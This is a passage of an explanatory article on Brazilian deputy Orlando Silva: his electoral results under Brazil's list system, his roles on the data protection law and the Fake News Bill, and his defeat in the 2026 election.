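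Few candidates reach the electoral quotient alone, so most deputies are elected partly by votes for other candidates. In October 2026, Sônia Guajajara of PSOL won a São Paulo seat with 54,207 votes, helped by Erika Hilton's 1,596,472 on the same list, according to Agência Brasil's *Eleições 2026* (2026).

Candidates who are not elected become alternates, ranked by their votes. An alternate who fills in for a minister can lose the seat at any time, because the minister is only on leave and may return.

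Silva won a seat in 2018 with 64,822 votes but missed one in 2022 with 108,059. Both totals were far below the electoral quotient, so he needed his list's votes each time and had to rank high enough among its candidates, as he did in 2018. In 2022 the Brazil of Hope Federation, which pools the votes of the PT, the PCdoB and the Green Party, won 11 seats in São Paulo, and 11 PT candidates finished ahead of him.

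The federation was still a reasonable choice for the PCdoB. Parties need a minimum national result to keep their public funding and broadcasting time, and parties in a federation can meet it jointly. In 2026, according to DIAP, the minimum was 2.5% of the national vote, spread over at least nine states, or 13 deputies similarly spread. A small party would struggle to reach that alone. But the federation also made Silva compete for a seat with some of the best-known PT politicians in the state.

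### His results, and two years on the city council

| Year | Office | Votes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | São Paulo city council | 19,739 | Missed a seat; took one in 2013 as an alternate |
| 2014 | Chamber of Deputies | 90,641 | Elected |
| 2018 | Chamber of Deputies | 64,822 | Elected |
| 2020 | Mayor of São Paulo | 12,254 | Lost |
| 2022 | Chamber of Deputies | 108,059 | First alternate; took a seat in 2023 |
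| 2026 | Chamber of Deputies | Unclear | Not among the 70 elected |

The 2012 election came less than a year after his resignation. The new mayor, Fernando Haddad of the PT, made the singer and PCdoB councillor Netinho de Paula his secretary for racial equality, and Silva took over Netinho's council seat. He sat on the government's side, since the PCdoB also held the post of vice-mayor. It is hard to point to a major measure of his from those two years. He left for Brasília as soon as he won a seat there.

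His worst result was in the 2020 mayoral election, when he ran against both the PT and PSOL and won about 0.2% of the vote. Unlike a candidate for deputy, he could not benefit from votes for others on a party list. The PCdoB may have put him forward partly to publicize its council candidates, since 2020 was the first year in which parties could not form coalitions for council elections.

### From Rousseff's deputy leader to the pandemic

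Silva took his seat in the Chamber on 1 February 2015 and became a deputy leader of the government of Rousseff, who had let him go in 2011. Deputy leaders of the government speak for the president on the floor and gather votes for her bills. In April 2016 the Chamber voted to send Rousseff for trial in the Senate, which removed her from office that August. Silva joined the opposition to her successor, Michel Temer, as a deputy leader of the minority.

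In 2017 he chaired the committee on labour, administration and public service. Temer's labour reform, the most important labour bill in decades, went through a special committee instead, which reduced the post's influence. The PCdoB opposed the reform, which let collective agreements override many provisions of the labour code, but it became law that July. Silva led the party's deputies in 2018.

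Silva had more effect on legislation during the Covid-19 pandemic, although he was in opposition to President Jair Bolsonaro. In March 2020 Bolsonaro's government asked Congress to recognise a state of public calamity, which would free it from that year's budget target. Silva wrote the decree that recognised the calamity. The decree also set up a joint committee of deputies and senators to monitor the emergency spending.

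He was then the Chamber's rapporteur for the government's emergency jobs programme, which let employers temporarily cut hours and pay or suspend contracts while the state paid workers part of the difference. Silva's version also extended a payroll tax break for industries that employ many people. Bolsonaro vetoed the extension, and Congress overrode the veto in November.

### The data protection law

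Silva's most lasting work as a legislator is probably the General Personal Data Protection Law, for which he was rapporteur in the Chamber. Brazil previously had only scattered rules on personal data. The Chamber passed his text in May 2018, the Senate followed in July and Temer signed it in August.

The law covers companies and public bodies. An organisation needs one of ten legal grounds to use someone's data, such as consent, a contract or a legal duty. People can ask to see, correct or delete the data an organisation holds about them. Fines can reach 2% of a company's revenue in Brazil, capped at R$50 million per violation.

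Businesses worried that a strict consent rule would make ordinary uses of data impractical. Silva's text partly addressed this concern by allowing companies to use data without consent when they have a "legitimate interest", meaning a justified purpose that the person's rights do not outweigh. It also gave organisations time to adapt before the law took effect. The compromise helped the bill pass Congress, but "legitimate interest" is vague, so much depends on how the regulator interprets it.

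Temer vetoed the planned data protection authority, arguing that Congress could not create an executive agency on its own initiative. In December 2018 he created one himself by provisional measure, a decree that takes effect at once but lapses unless Congress approves it. He placed the authority inside the president's office, an awkward position for a body that had to supervise the government's own use of data.

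Silva also became rapporteur of that measure. He could not make the authority independent immediately, so he defined its status as temporary and included a review within two years. The authority gained formal autonomy in 2022.

The 2018 law let people ask for a human to review decisions made solely by computer, for example on credit. Temer's measure kept the review but no longer required a human to do it. Silva's text also restored that requirement, but let the authority adjust it to the size of the organisation and the kind of processing. Bolsonaro vetoed the requirement in July 2019, arguing that it would burden companies, especially start-ups, and the law took effect without it in September 2020.

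### The Fake News Bill

Silva had less success with Bill 2630, which would regulate social media platforms and messaging services. In June 2020, the Senate passed a first version that focused on fake accounts and mass messaging. As the Chamber's rapporteur, Silva made it a much broader bill on the largest companies' duties to their users and the public.

His April 2023 version of the bill applied to services with more than ten million monthly users in Brazil. They would have had to assess the risks their systems created and act against certain kinds of illegal content, including incitement to attack democratic institutions, terrorism, racism and crimes against children. Courts could have held them liable if they failed in this duty during a declared period of serious risk. They would also have been liable for damage from posts they were paid to promote. The bill also covered transparency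 reports and payments to news organisations.

Under Brazil's 2014 internet law, a platform was generally liable for a user's post only if it disobeyed a court order to remove the post. Supporters of the bill thought this gave companies too little reason to act while a harmful post was spreading. The storming of government buildings in Brasília on 8 January 2023, which participants had organised partly online, and a series of attacks on schools that spring made the argument more urgent.

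Opponents called it the "censorship bill". Bolsonaro's supporters and many evangelical deputies said that companies facing liability would remove lawful opinions to be safe, and that the government would end up deciding what was true. Google and Telegram campaigned against the bill by appealing directly to their users.

Silva replied that platforms were already removing posts under their own rules, with little explanation, and that his bill would give users notice and a right to appeal. He added a guarantee for religious expression to the bill. He dropped the new supervisory body proposed in an earlier draft because opponents had presented it as a ministry of truth.

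These changes answered only part of the objection. The right to appeal would have helped people whose posts were removed by mistake, but companies would still have had an incentive to remove too much. Silva dropped the supervisor to win votes, although the bill needed one, and he still did not have enough votes. The bill still imposed a general duty on platforms but no longer made clear who would judge whether they had met it.

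In April 2022 a motion to fast-track the bill fell eight votes short. A second attempt succeeded in April 2023, and the Chamber scheduled the vote for 2 May. That day Silva asked the speaker, Arthur Lira, to take the bill off the agenda, and Lira agreed. In April 2024 Lira said the bill had no prospect of passing and announced a working group to start again, setting Silva's text aside.

Some of its ideas became law by other routes. In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that platforms could be liable for several kinds of illegal content without a prior court order, and for paid promotion. Congress passed a separate law on protecting children online later that year. But Jornal de Brasília's *Bancada digital no Congresso, ampliada na eleição, pretende reverter boa parte* (2026) reports that the "digital caucus" in Congress, enlarged in the 2026 election, wants to undo much of the regulation of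 big technology companies. The caucus might also revive regulation to counter what it sees as the companies' bias against conservatives.

### Sport, race and artificial intelligence in his third term

Silva returned to the Chamber in 2023 as the alternate for Luiz Marinho, a PT deputy whom Lula had made labour minister. In 2025 he was a full member of the constitution and justice committee, which examines almost every bill, according to his official profile, Câmara dos Deputados' *Orlando Silva*. The profile lists 140 proposals of his own that year and 18 reports on other members' proposals. Such totals are a poor measure of influence, because the Chamber also counts minor procedural requests as proposals.

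In May 2025 Silva became rapporteur of a bill to make permanent the tax incentive for sport that Lula had signed in 2006, when Silva was sports minister. Congress had given the original incentive an expiry date and had to keep renewing it, which made long projects harder to plan. Lula signed the permanent version in November 2025.

In September 2025 Silva also became rapporteur of a constitutional amendment to create a national fund for racial equality, which would give policies against racial inequality their own source of money. When he was at UNE, his party had treated race as secondary to class.

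Silva had a smaller formal role in legislation on artificial intelligence. His Câmara dos Deputados profile lists him as an alternate member of the special committee on Bill 2338 of 2023, so he could vote there only in place of an absent full member. The bill, which the Senate passed in December 2024, sets stricter duties for AI systems that pose greater risks to people's safety or rights. It also gives people affected by high-risk systems a right to an explanation and to human review. Silva had tried to keep a similar right to human review in the data protection law in 2019.

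In June 2026 he was still one of his party's main voices in the justice committee. He and Renildo Calheiros, a PCdoB deputy from Pernambuco, opposed an attempt to vote on lowering the age of criminal responsibility from 18 to 16. According to Alfaia (2026), in *Deputados do PCdoB denunciam “manobra grosseira” com PEC da maioridade*, published by the party-aligned news site *Vermelho*, they accused Bolsonaro's allies of a "gross manoeuvre" with the coming election in mind.

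### The 2026 election

The PCdoB knew that Silva's seat was at risk, and its resolution for the São Paulo city conference in November 2025 made raising his vote one of the party's tasks for the following year (PCdoB, 2025). He could campaign on his standing in Brasília. In June 2026 the newspaper Correio da Manhã (2026) named him among the São Paulo deputies on an annual list of the most influential members of Congress. In July the newspaper described his seat as the only one the party held for São Paulo in the Chamber (Correio da Manhã, 2026).

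DIAP listed him that month as seeking another term. It expected sitting deputies to lose only if their party or federation failed to reach 80% of the quotient. That proved wrong in São Paulo, where the federation won 11 seats on 4 October, as many as in 2022, and PT candidates again took all of them. Silva is not among the winners, and neither are three PT deputies whom DIAP had also listed as candidates: Alfredinho, Rui Falcão and Paulo Teixeira, Lula's former minister for agrarian development. Four seats went to newcomers to the federation's group of deputies, including Luna Zarattini, whose 233,733 votes were the most on the list.

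Silva's vote total and his rank among the alternates are unclear, but he must have received fewer votes than João Paulo Cunha, the last of the federation's winners, who had 109,548. Even Silva's best previous result, 108,059 votes in 2022, would have left him 1,489 short. On other lists, 24 candidates won seats with fewer votes than Cunha. The federation won 11 seats, but, as four years earlier, too many of its other candidates received more votes than Silva.

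Despite the defeat, Silva can keep his seat until the current term ends on 31 January 2027, as long as Marinho remains on leave. Ministers who wanted to stand in October had to leave the cabinet about six months earlier, but DIAP listed Marinho as not standing for any office, so he had no electoral reason to reclaim the seat.

The 2022 list of alternates expires in February 2027, and Silva would then need a place on the new one. From there he could return to the chamber if enough of the federation's 11 deputies left for a ministry or a post in state or city government. In 2023, three of its São Paulo deputies joined Lula's cabinet, which opened seats for three alternates. Three departures would give Silva a seat only if he finished among the first three alternates, and Teixeira, Falcão and Alfredinho may all be ahead of him.
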